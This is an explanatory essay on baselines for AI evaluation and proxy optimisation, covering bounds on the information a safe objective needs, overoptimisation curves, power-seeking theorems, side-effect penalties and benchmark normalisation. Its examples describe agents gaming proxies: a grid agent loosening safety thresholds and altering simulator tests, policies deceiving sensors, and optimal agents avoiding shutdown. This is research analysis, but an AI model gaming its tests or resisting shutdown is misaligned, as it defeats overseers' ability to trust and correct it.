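Because V₀ is a maximum, it can exceed the average outcome of random actions. If the water agent chose at random among working valve commands, it might score 0.30. A policy of never issuing a command is equally uninformed and scores 0.50, so V₀ would be at least 0.50. Marklund and colleagues treat V₀ as the value of the designer's position before anyone deploys an AI, and they expect all uninformed policies to be about equally good in the settings they have in mind. That expectation is an assumption about the environment,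 plausible where an agent needs skill to have any effect but doubtful where every available action has one.

The paper's main example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. The contemporary value is the value of running the grid as people run it now. A superintelligent agent that does nothing preserves that value, and one that acts at random causes small disruptions at most, because even writing a code change that the maintainers would accept takes considerable competence.

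The primordial value is the equivalent baseline for the reward function rather than the policy. It is the expected true reward when a fully capable agent maximises the best uninformed reward function. The humanoid robot falls over under a random policy, but it would be far more dangerous if it were superintelligent and maximised the score a random network gave its camera images.

In this paper, a catastrophe means expected performance below a safety threshold V†. The threshold can lie anywhere in the wide range between the contemporary value V₀ and a point slightly above the primordial value (the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward obtained there). How severe a catastrophe has to be therefore depends on the chosen threshold. If the threshold were right at V₀, losing a few minutes' electricity would count as one.

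### How much information a safe goal requires

Real proxies contain some information about what people want. The grid agent's reward might depend on the number of outages and on whether its code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent can therefore reduce outages by loosening the thresholds and keep passing the tests by modifying the simulator. Both changes raise its reward, and together they create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

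The designers could forbid these two tricks once they knew of them. Marklund and colleagues argue that the list of possible tricks is too long to rule out in advance, and their Theorem 1 puts a number on the difficulty. If a fully capable agent maximises the proxy and the expected true reward reaches V†, then

information in the proxy about the true reward ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ q)

Here q is the primordial term, the point slightly above the primordial value defined earlier. The KL divergence is between two biased coins, which land heads with probabilities V† and q respectively. An agent that knows its environment and aims for a particular outcome has some chance of bringing it about. The attainability p is the highest such chance for any single outcome, after averaging over the environments the agent might face.

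With V† = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p at one in a million, the divergence is

0.5 × log2(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log2(0.5/0.99) = 2.82 - 0.49 = 2.33 bits

Dividing by p gives about 2.3 million bits. If every outcome is worth either 1 or 0, a primordial term of 0.01 means about one outcome in 2,700 is worth 1.

The proof shows why the two factors multiply. On average, an agent can put at most probability p on each outcome, so its expected reward is at most the average reward of the top 1/p outcomes in the proxy's ranking, here the top million. A typical outcome has almost no reward, so a ranking whose top million average 0.5 must contain information about a million outcomes, at least 2.33 bits each on average. Rewards are independent across outcomes, so information about one does not help with another, and the bits for each outcome must be added together.

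The attainability matters far more than the primordial term, as a few other cases with V† = 0.5 show.

| Primordial term q | Attainability p | Bits per outcome | Total bits required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 | 2,300 |
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 | 2.3 million |
| 0.000001 | 1 in a million | 9.0 | 9.0 million |
| 0.01 | 1 in a trillion | 2.3 | 2.3 trillion |

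Whether these totals are prohibitive depends on how the designers supply the information. A person choosing the better of two responses supplies at most one bit, so 2.3 million bits would take at least 2.3 million comparisons. That is expensive but possible, and the same information would fit in a computer file of about 0.3 megabytes. The paper's claim that a safe objective is out of reach therefore rests on much larger numbers.

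Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome of the grid example might take terabytes, since an outcome is a whole history of prompts, data and logs, and that the agent would need a contingency plan with millions or billions of outcomes. But the information required per outcome in the theorem depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. For it to reach one terabyte at V† = 0.5, the primordial term would have to be around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Good histories may be far less rare than that, because most of the detail in a long log makes no difference to anyone.

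The bound also depends on where the scale puts zero. Replacing every reward r by 0.5 + 0.5r changes no preferences, but it moves the threshold to 0.75 and the primordial term to 0.505. The bound then falls to 0.18 bits per outcome and about 180,000 bits in total. Both bounds are true, so the larger is the one to use. Marklund and colleagues get it with a scale whose zero is close to the primordial value.

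### What the theorem assumes about goals and the world

The most obvious simplification in Theorem 1 is that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one future is good gives the agent no information about a future that differs from it by one email. People's preferences don't work this way, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their Theorem 2 allows the agent to generalise in an idealised way by dividing the outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the chance of reaching a group instead of a single outcome.

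The answer now depends on how attainable the groups are. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping is unlikely to help much, because similar outcomes in a deterministic environment should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, so reaching the group is exactly as hard as reaching one member.

The bound is much lower if outcomes are attainable independently of one another. Suppose a group contains a million such outcomes, each attainable in one environment out of a million. The chance that the agent can reach at least one member, and therefore the group, is 63 per cent. With the same threshold and primordial term, the bound drops from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits.

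The second picture seems closer to the truth for differences that the agent doesn't control. Two histories of the water network may differ only in tomorrow's rainfall, and the weather determines which of them is attainable. The agent can still reach the group "the network runs much as it does today", since the engineers manage it every day. If that group fairly describes what the city wants, the theorem no longer shows that a safe goal is hard to specify. The theorem gives only a minimum, though, so this doesn't prove that specifying one is easy. It may still be hard to define "much as it does today" in a way that a very capable agent cannot exploit, for reasons that a count of bits doesn't measure.

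Theorem 1 also assumes that the true reward is independent of the set of outcome distributions that the agent can bring about, so knowing what is possible would reveal nothing about what is good. The reward can still be related to which policy leads to each outcome, and the gap between the contemporary and primordial values depends on that relationship. In the water example, 980,000 of the million policies lead to an outcome that people like, because people built the network to work when nobody interferes. An agent with a random goal considers only whether some policy leads to an outcome, not how many do. If the true reward were independent of the whole environment, including which policy leads to which outcome, an uninformed policy would do no better on average than an agent with a random goal, and there would be no gap.

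Independence from the attainable set is also questionable. People build pumps and pipes to make clean water attainable, so what the machinery can do is evidence about what its owners want. Marklund and colleagues discuss having the agent learn from this evidence as a possible mitigation, along with continuing human feedback and an agent that asks when it is uncertain. Their theorems cover only an objective that designers fix before the agent learns about its environment.

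The reward must also depend only on outcomes, never on how the agent produced them. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist, unlike objectives that judge the actions themselves, such as training a system to imitate people. They state that their results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial development. However, they note that developers usually stop training early and then deploy a system with fixed parameters, which does not explicitly optimise any such objective. Some researchers worry that these systems may still behave as if they were optimising one, and Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when such systems are safe to future work.

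### Limited optimisation can beat the contemporary value

A proxy with too little information for full optimisation can still be useful. Marklund and colleagues prove this in a third theorem, Goldilocks' law. The agent starts from a uniform mixture of the best uninformed policies, whose expected value is V₀. It then reweights the policies by their expected proxy reward. The formula is the same as for training with a KL penalty, except that the optimisation pressure λ replaces 1/β.

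Suppose a large set of policies looked equally good before anyone knew the environment. About nine tenths leave the water network unchanged, with a true utility of 0.50 and a proxy reward of 0. About one tenth make a modest improvement, with a true utility of 0.60 and a proxy reward of 1. One in a million deceives the pressure sensors, with a true utility of 0.02 and a proxy reward of 3. The contemporary value is then 0.51.

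| Optimisation pressure λ | Expected true utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.510 |
| 1 | 0.523 |
| 3 | 0.568 |
| 4 | 0.572 |
| 5 | 0.496 |
| 6 | 0.243 |
| 10 | 0.020 |

Mild pressure makes the improving policies more likely while the deceptive ones are still too rare to matter. Between λ = 4 and λ = 6, the deceptive policies come to dominate, and the value falls from its peak to less than half its starting level. A developer watching only the proxy reward would see it rise throughout.

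The theorem is weaker than the table might suggest. It proves that for any limit on information, however small, some proxy within the limit and some λ above zero give an expected value above V₀, provided that the starting policies are not all equally good in the true environment. The developer's own proxy may not be one of the useful ones, and a proxy that favoured the worse policies would lower the value from the first step. The theorem also does not establish where the peak is or how large the gain is, and with very little information the gain could be tiny.

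### Where a pretrained model would lie

Neither the contemporary nor the primordial value describes a pretrained model. The model has learned from human text how pumps work and what people want from them, so it has information about both the environment and the true reward. It also does not optimise an arbitrary reward function, since it was trained only to predict text.

One could bring the pretrained model within the definitions by treating the training text as background knowledge and counting only the uncertainty that remains after reading it. The model would then be an uninformed policy, because it provides no information beyond the text. But V₀ would become the value of the best policy anyone could devise after reading the whole corpus, which the pretrained model could not exceed and might fall far below. More importantly, the reason for calling the baseline harmless would no longer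 apply, because an untrained network lacks the information to do damage, whereas a model trained on the manuals has it.

What the model does with its knowledge depends on the text it continues. If it continues a conscientious engineer's log, it should act roughly as such engineers do and achieve about the same value as present practice, perhaps a little more. If it continues a saboteur's log, it may sabotage the network competently. Suppose the first kind of session is worth 0.55 and the second 0.02. The average stays above the engineers' unaided 0.50 as long as less than 9.4 per cent of sessions are sabotage. A pretrained model could therefore beat inaction on average while wrecking the network in nearly one session out of eleven.

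A pretrained model would thus probably lie near the contemporary value on average, but with a spread of outcomes that no untrained network has. The spread matters under optimisation because, if sabotage happens to score well on the proxy, selection makes it more common. This takes far less selection than finding a destructive policy among random commands. For the same reason, a system that adds almost nothing to its pretrained model on average can be a dangerous starting point for stronger optimisation.

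### How a wrong goal destroys value

Marklund and colleagues show that a wrong goal is dangerous when bad outcomes far outnumber good ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), give a mechanism that doesn't depend on random rewards. They describe the state of the world by a list of features, all of which people value. Resources are limited, so beyond some point an increase in one feature requires a decrease in another. The proxy omits some of the features, and optimisation drives each of those to its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes.

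*Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical critique of this model, illustrates the model with a world of two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best feasible state has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy counts only happiness. Fully optimising the proxy produces 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so true utility is 4.25.

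Whether this is harmful depends on the baseline. A world that started with 3 of each feature (a total of 6) has lost 1.75, while a world that started with 2 of each (a total of 4) has gained 0.25. Neth calls the shortfall from the status quo the actual proxy loss, which is 1.75 in the first world and -0.25 in the second. The ideal proxy loss is the shortfall from the best feasible state, which is 2.40 in both worlds.

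Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for harm, Compactness, requires that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. They prove that when Compactness holds, optimisation pushes true utility below any given level, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough. Neth objects that real features may not be able to fall that far. In the world that started at 2 and 2, Compactness holds but optimisation does no harm, because beauty cannot go below 0. The condition also excludes any utility function with a lower limit, so it cannot apply to the water network, whose score lies between 0 and 1, even though optimising a proxy can ruin the network.

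Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Full proxy optimisation then always misses the best outcome. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Full proxy optimisation then leaves things worse than they are today. Actual Balance holds in the world that started at 3 and 3, where no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but fails in the world that started at 2 and 2.

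An academic department that maximises its number of publications may improve its research by trading a little significance per paper for many more papers. But if no number of papers without any significance would be as good as what the department produces now, Actual Balance holds and the department will eventually be worse off than if it had never adopted the target.

Actual Balance suits the dispute over the zero point because it uses only the ranking of states from better to worse, so an evaluator can apply it without choosing a zero or a unit of utility. It requires a status quo, however, and Neth defends it by arguing that the present world is at least somewhat well rounded. This empirical claim is more convincing for a working water network than for a failing one.

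In the model, every increase in a feature uses resources, which rules out improvements that need no extra resources, such as replacing a bad pump schedule with a good one that uses the same electricity. An optimiser that found many of these could raise the features in the proxy for some time without harming the others. The results also describe only the end of the process. As Neth points out, they do not show how soon the harm begins, and a proxy may improve matters for a long time first.

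Neth therefore proposes a modest remedy called "chill optimization", in which the designer optimises the best available proxy, stops when things start to get worse, and looks for a better proxy. The designer only needs to know whether true utility is rising or falling. In the table for Goldilocks' law, someone with that knowledge would stop near λ = 4. The remedy might not improve on the starting point, because utility could fall immediately. It also assumes that the system allows people to switch it off.

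Turner, Smith and colleagues examine that last assumption for arbitrary goals in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They study agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among nine others. If the rewards of the ten final states are independent random draws from the same distribution, shutdown is the best choice for only one goal in ten. With a million final states, it is best for one goal in a million. An agent that chose its first move by flipping a coin would shut down half the time in either case.

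Their general theorem starts from any reward function, with no need for random draws, and considers all the ways of shuffling its rewards among the states. If one choice leaves open a set of options that contains a copy of the options another choice leaves open, the first is optimal for at least half of the shuffled versions. Keeping options open, and so avoiding shutdown, is useful for most goals in many environments. The result implies harm only if we also assume that the agent's control comes at people's expense, as it does when both need the same resources. The theorem also covers only optimal policies, and training may not produce one.

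### Inaction and random action as baselines for side effects

Researchers who design penalties for side effects must choose a zero, because the penalty measures an agent's effects against some alternative. They generally use inaction, but a random baseline gives a different result when the available actions are powerful.

Suppose the water agent chooses from ten valve commands, two of which flood a street. An agent that issues 50 commands at random will cause ten floods on average. If the penalty applies only to damage beyond this random baseline, the agent can cause ten floods without penalty. If it applies to any departure from the baseline, an agent that causes no floods is penalised for the ten it avoided. An inaction baseline penalises the agent for every flood it causes, but not for leaving streets dry.

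Using inaction as the baseline creates a different problem when the world would have got worse without the agent. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* describes an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent is penalised for departing from the future in which it did nothing and the vase broke, it has a reason to put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. A water agent under the same penalty might repair a leak and then reopen it.

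Researchers can remove this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. But this stepwise comparison also attaches no penalty to coffee spilled in the car on the winding road.

Random steering would crash that car just as inaction would, so a random baseline is no better there. A more useful zero for the car is a policy designed to be safe, such as slowing down and pulling over. The designer needs to know something about roads and cars to specify that policy, but not to specify "do nothing" or "act at random".

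## Random play as the zero of a score

Researchers who train agents on video games measured random play long before the arguments about AI catastrophe. Each game on the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, counts points on its own scale, so an average of raw scores over many games would mean little. The usual remedy is the human-normalised score:

(score - random) / (human - random)

This is the normalised score from the water example, with random play as the baseline and a human player's score in place of the best attainable value. An agent that beats the human therefore scores above 1, or 100 per cent.

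*Atari-5* (2022) lists the standard reference scores for 57 games. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, random play scores 1.72 and the human 30.5. In Atlantis, where the player defends a city, random play scores 12,850 and the human 29,028.1. Two agents that reach about two thirds of the human's points then get different results:

- 20 points in Breakout: (20 - 1.72) / (30.5 - 1.72) = 0.64
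- 20,000 points in Atlantis: (20,000 - 12,850) / (29,028.1 - 12,850) = 0.44

Subtracting the random score has the opposite effect for an agent far above the human. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat the human reference in all 57 games. The agent's Atlantis score of about 1.53 million is 53 times the human's, but its margin over random play is 94 times the human's. A few such results can dominate an average, and earlier agents with very high scores in some games had learned almost nothing in others. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore counted the games in which an agent beat the human.

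The formula is least reliable when the human does little better than random play. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, the usual reference scores are -18.55 for random play and -16.4 for the human. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), which introduced the standard software for Atari research, reports that an agent could score 0 in this game by not playing. Under the formula, a score of 0 is 18.55 / 2.15, or 863 per cent of human performance.

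### What moves the zero

The score of a random agent depends on the actions it can choose from. The Atari joystick allows 18 actions, which are nine stick positions with or without the button. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road full of cars, and an agent that chooses uniformly among these actions moves it down as often as up. Bellemare and colleagues measured a random score of 0.0. Repeating the best single action scored 21.0, while the best of their five learning agents scored 19.1. If the downward moves had been unavailable, random play would also have moved the chicken forward, and the random score used as zero would have been higher.

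How long each action lasts also matters. The random agent in that study chose a new action on every frame, while the learning agents acted once every five frames. Independent random moves largely cancel, so the typical distance covered in N frames grows with √N. If each action lasts k frames, the distance grows with √(kN). A random agent that held each action for five frames would therefore travel about 2.2 times as far.

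Episode length matters for a similar reason. A random agent that survives can keep collecting points until time runs out, which was after five minutes in the 2012 experiments. More attempts also make a rare success more likely. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt has a 63 per cent chance of happening at least once in 10,000 attempts.

Random play scores well in some games. In Video Pinball, it scored 20,021, while the best learning agent scored 16,871. In other games, such as Private Eye, an agent may need hundreds of actions before it earns its first reward. With 18 actions available, random play produces even a particular sequence of five only about once in 1.9 million tries.

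Published random-play scores for the same game differ widely. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, uses some reference scores that differ from the usual ones.

| Game | Random score, Bellemare and colleagues | Usual reference | *Turning Sand to Gold* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 2,335.4 | 10,780.5 | 10,780.5 |
| Atlantis | 33,058.4 | 12,850.0 | 13,463.0 |
| Private Eye | -754.0 | 24.9 | 662.8 |

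The random score for Atlantis in the first column is higher than the usual human score of 29,028.1. An evaluator who normalised with these two scores would get a negative denominator, so better play would lower the normalised score.

The human reference score also varies between sources. For Krull, the two later sets have the same random score of 1,598, but the human score is 2,665.5 in one and 2,109.1 in the other. An agent with 2,100 points therefore gets 47 per cent on the first and 98 per cent on the second. The gap is far larger in Seaquest. The 2012 study used a beginner's score of 156 as the human reference, while the usual set uses a professional's score of 42,054.7. One of the 2012 learning agents scored 664.8, which is 1,158 per cent of human performance on the 2012 scale and 1.4 per cent on the usual one.

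Researchers can still compare agents across papers if every paper uses the same reference scores. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) therefore treats the usual random and human scores as fixed constants. Even with shared constants, 100 per cent doesn't mean the same level of skill in every game.

### How much random play reveals about good play

Random play can have a very low average score and still show which action is best. Suppose the water agent has to set several valves in turn and earns a reward only if the final setting is right. If it acts at random after opening the first valve, it succeeds in 3 runs out of 100, compared with 1 in 100 after closing it. An agent that also chooses the first action at random succeeds in 2 runs out of 100. An agent that compares the figures for opening and closing opens the valve, and if the same comparison identifies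 the right action at each later step, it succeeds every time.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, assembled 155 deterministic environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from a collection of generated video games, and 33 small grid worlds. They enumerated all the states of each environment to calculate the exact value of taking any action and then playing randomly. In 104 of the 155, always taking the action with the highest such value was optimal.

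They also trained agents with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from the experiment with the word "the", for up to five million steps.

| Acting greedily on the value of random play | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO thus succeeded in 77 per cent of the environments where the shortcut works and in 29 per cent of the others.

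The researchers built a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), on this finding. At each step, it tries every possible sequence of the next k actions and completes each sequence m times with random play. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the best average reward, and repeats the process from the new state. With A actions to choose from, the effective horizon is

H = k + log_A(m)

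for the k and m that make this number smallest while giving GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. With three actions, k = 1 and m = 81, H is 1 + 4 = 5. An episode of T steps then requires T² × A^H steps of experience in total, which is 607,500 for T = 50. In the worst case, an algorithm might have to try a large share of all 3^50 possible sequences.

The effective horizon, H, depends on how rewards are spread across action sequences. If only one full sequence of actions earns any reward, random play almost never finds it, and H is close to the episode length. If each correct action adds to the reward, H is small, even when the agent receives the whole reward at the end. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, H is at most 10.2.

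Across the environments that PPO solved, the number of steps predicted from the effective horizon H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the effective horizon also predicts how much a pretrained policy will speed up learning, if GORP completes the sequences with that policy instead of random play.

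These results make "much better than random" weaker evidence of sophisticated ability. In two thirds of the environments, an agent could reach the maximum score by averaging the results of enough random playouts and always choosing the action with the best average. A stricter test would compare a trained agent with GORP after the same number of steps. GORP found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN, another standard algorithm, in more than half of the environments.

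However, the environments were deterministic and lasted at most 200 steps, and some were cut short to keep the number of states manageable. The effective horizon also does not account for generalisation, the ability to apply what worked in one state to similar ones. On seven full-length Atari games, which were also deterministic, GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two games and one of them in three others.

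### Fewer harms than a random agent

A random baseline can also serve as the reference for harm. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based adventure games with more than half a million scenes. It measures the rewards an agent earns and the harms it causes. It reports the harms as a percentage of those a random agent causes, so an agent with a harm score of 100 is as harmful as one that acts at random.

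What a figure below 100 means depends on how much each agent achieved. The following results are invented.

| Player | Points | Harmful acts | Harms relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 10 | 20 | 100% |
| Agent that ends the game early | 0 | 2 | 10% |
| Tested agent | 60 | 18 | 90% |
| Careful human | 60 | 5 | 25% |

The tested agent causes fewer harms than the random one, but more than three times as many as the careful human caused in earning the same points. Judged by harms alone, the player that ended the game early is the best. An agent could also exceed 100 only because it got further into the story and faced more decisions, even if it chose the harmful option less often each time. The evaluator therefore has to consider points and harms together. A competent, careful player is a better reference for avoidable harm than a random agent.

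The random agent is not harmless here either, because the options an adventure game offers for advancing the plot can include theft and violence. As with the water agent's valve commands, a more dangerous set of options would make every other agent look better relative to the random one.

### Scoring improbability under random choice

Another approach dispenses with points altogether and asks how often random choice would do as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described optimisation power as the ability to reach outcomes high in a preference ordering. *A universal score for optimizers*, a forum post, turns this into a number called the C-score. With logarithms to base 2, it is

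C = -log2(share of available actions that are at least as good as the chosen one)

The C-score gives 6.6 bits to an action in the top 1 per cent and 10.0 bits to one in the top 0.1 per cent. It uses only the ranking of outcomes, so it doesn't require a zero or a unit for utility. A commenter thought this discarded too much information. An agent that picks the middle option from utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1 gets the same score as one that picks the middle option from 0, 0.1 and 1, though the first falls 0.1 short of the best option and the second falls 0.9 short. The post's author replied that both agents optimise equally well in a deterministic game, where only the order of the outcomes matters.

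Random choice doesn't score 0 on average. If there are many actions and no ties, the share in the formula is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so the average score is 1.44 bits.

The same commenter pointed out that the C-score depends on how one represents the actions. The water agent, for example, has a million possible policies. Twenty of them lead to the best outcome, so reaching it scores log2(1,000,000/20) = 15.6 bits. Leaving the network alone scores only 0.03 bits, because 98 per cent of policies do at least as well. If an evaluator merges all the policies that lead to the same outcome, 1,001 options remain. Only the best outcome beats leaving the network alone, so leaving it alone now scores log2(1,001/2) = 9.0 bits.

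The post also describes a problem that arises when a game repeats. An agent picks a number from 1 to 10 and receives that number as its utility. Picking 8 scores 1.7 bits, since three of the ten numbers are at least as good. If the agent picks 8 in every round and its utility is the total, the score rises to 2.7 bits for two rounds and 8.5 bits for ten. The agent's choices are no better, but the score rises because a random player is less likely to average 8 or more over more rounds.

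A commenter suggested drawing random computer programs instead of random actions, with shorter programs more likely. A short program can pick 9 every time, and its probability doesn't fall as the game gets longer. If that probability is one in a million, an agent that always picks 8 can never score more than about 20 bits. The score no longer grows without limit, but it now depends on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. A pretrained model would supply another distribution, in which actions common in human text are likely.

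Even with an agreed distribution, the C-score of a strong agent is hard to measure. If 10,000 random actions all do worse than the agent's choice, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident only that the score is at least 11.7 bits. The post suggests using a stronger optimiser to sample good actions more often and then correcting for the bias, but this requires a system at least as capable as the one under test.

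### Random play and human players in 2026

ARC-AGI-3, an interactive benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, uses random play to screen its games and human play to score them. An agent sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, click any cell, or both. It has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the developers tested whether random play could beat a level.

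Random agents first played for up to 50,000 steps to catch trivial games, then for a million steps to check that no level after the first could be won by chance. A map of the states that a player could reach was also used to calculate or bound the probability of a random win, which was limited to 1 in 10,000. The map is useful because a million steps may not contain many attempts. If each attempt took 100 steps, random agents would fail to win a level with a winning chance of exactly 1 in 10,000 in 37 per cent of million-step tests.

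The first level of each game is a tutorial, and the developers accept that a random agent will sometimes win it. In one game, the chance is 1 in 355. Level 1 counts for one fifteenth of the score in a game with five levels, so a single random attempt at it would earn at most 0.02 per cent of the total on average. At release, the four leading models on the benchmark scored 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, so luck had to contribute this little for differences in score to be meaningful. Scores have since risen steeply, and in September 2026 the foundation measured 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

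These checks concern only uninformed random play. A click can land on any of 4,096 cells, so the chance of hitting three particular cells in order is about 1 in 69 billion. If the agent recognises ten objects and clicks only on those, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. The winner of a 2025 preview competition used a neural network to predict which actions would change the picture and explored those. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58 per cent. Like the runner-up, it relied on broad exploration to find a winning combination by chance.

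The scoring rule discourages such searches by counting every action. The score for each completed level is the square of the ratio of the human's action count to the agent's, with a cap for agents that use fewer actions than the human. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that exploration therefore lowers the score, since an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human keeps only 25 per cent of the credit. The official evaluation stops an agent at five times the human count, where a completed level is worth 4 per cent.

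The human count comes from members of the public who had never seen the game. Ten people tried each game, and the developers kept only the games that at least two of them solved completely. For each level, the developers rank the people who finished by number of actions and take the upper median, for example the third best of five. The formula doesn't include random play. An agent that completes no levels scores zero, and the screening keeps random agents' scores close to zero.

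*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's earlier report, presents comparing human and AI learning efficiency as a central purpose of the metric. A human reference makes sense for this purpose because a gain over random play would show little about how efficiently an agent learns. An agent could beat random play by a wide margin and still need a hundred times as many actions as a person.

Human players are also a problematic reference, as Bellemare and colleagues warned in 2012. They often play without trying to maximise the score, and they know things about the world that an agent may not. ARC-AGI-3's developers try to limit both effects by paying people for each game they solve and by keeping words, numbers and familiar symbols out of the games.

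Collecting such data is expensive, and other benchmarks sometimes use a similar formula without it. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies a squared score to a set of mazes, with 70 per cent of the permitted number of steps instead of the human count. The researchers based that figure on test runs by the benchmark's team and state that it is not a calibrated human baseline. An agent that finds the exit by chance at the last permitted step still gets 49 per cent for the maze, compared with 4 per cent for a level completed at the limit in ARC-AGI-3.

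## Reward curves measured from the starting model

Random play is a poor zero point for a language model, because random tokens don't answer any question. Researchers who study how the optimisation of these models goes wrong usually set zero at the starting model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which reports an OpenAI experiment that later studies have often copied. They tracked true reward as a policy moved away from the starting model, and found that the reward first rises and then falls, a decline they call overoptimisation.

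### A gold model in place of people

Tracing such a curve with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept another 10,000 for testing. Because the gold score is the true utility by definition, the researchers could easily measure it for any response.

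"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" starts from a GPT-3 model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, that was already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, and optimises it against a proxy reward model with best-of-n sampling and with PPO. The paper shifts every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averages 0, and rescales the gold scores to a variance of 1. Zero is therefore the average score of a fine-tuned policy, not of a raw pretrained model, and a gold score of 0.6 means 0.6 standard deviations above that average.

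One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table gives some of the answers that best-of-n chose using a proxy with 12 million parameters.

| Draws | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | -0.19 | -0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.897 | -0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.900 | 0.27 |
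| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table, while the gold score goes up and down. The researchers get a smooth curve only by averaging over many prompts. The gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do, so it too is an imperfect proxy for human judgement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

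### The peak and the break-even point

Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted their average gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a - b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a - b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In each formula, the KL divergence at which the gain has fallen back to zero is a fixed multiple of the KL divergence at the peak.

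For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a - 2bd, so the gold score peaks at d = a/2b, where it equals a²/4b. (A caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but a/2b is the value of d at the maximum.) The score returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the value of d at the peak. Because KL is the square of d, this break-even point has four times the KL of the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is a - b log d - b. The score therefore peaks when log d = a/b - 1, where its value is b × d. It returns to zero when log d = a/b, at a d that is e times as large. The KL at this break-even point is therefore e², or about 7.4, times the KL at the peak.

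In an invented example, a is 0.6 for best-of-n and 0.358 for reinforcement learning, and b is 0.15 for both. Both methods then reach a maximum gold score of 0.60.

| KL in nats | Draws for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 147 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 50 | Not feasible | – | 0.46 |
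| 118 | Not feasible | – | 0.00 |

Best-of-n reaches its highest gain at 147 draws and would lose all of it only at 24 million. The decline is slow at first, so a developer who slightly overshoots the peak loses little. At twice the peak's KL, best-of-n keeps 83 per cent of its highest gain and reinforcement learning keeps 92 per cent. Best-of-n has lost half its gain at 2.9 times the peak's KL, and reinforcement learning at 4.6 times.

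### How far the measurements went

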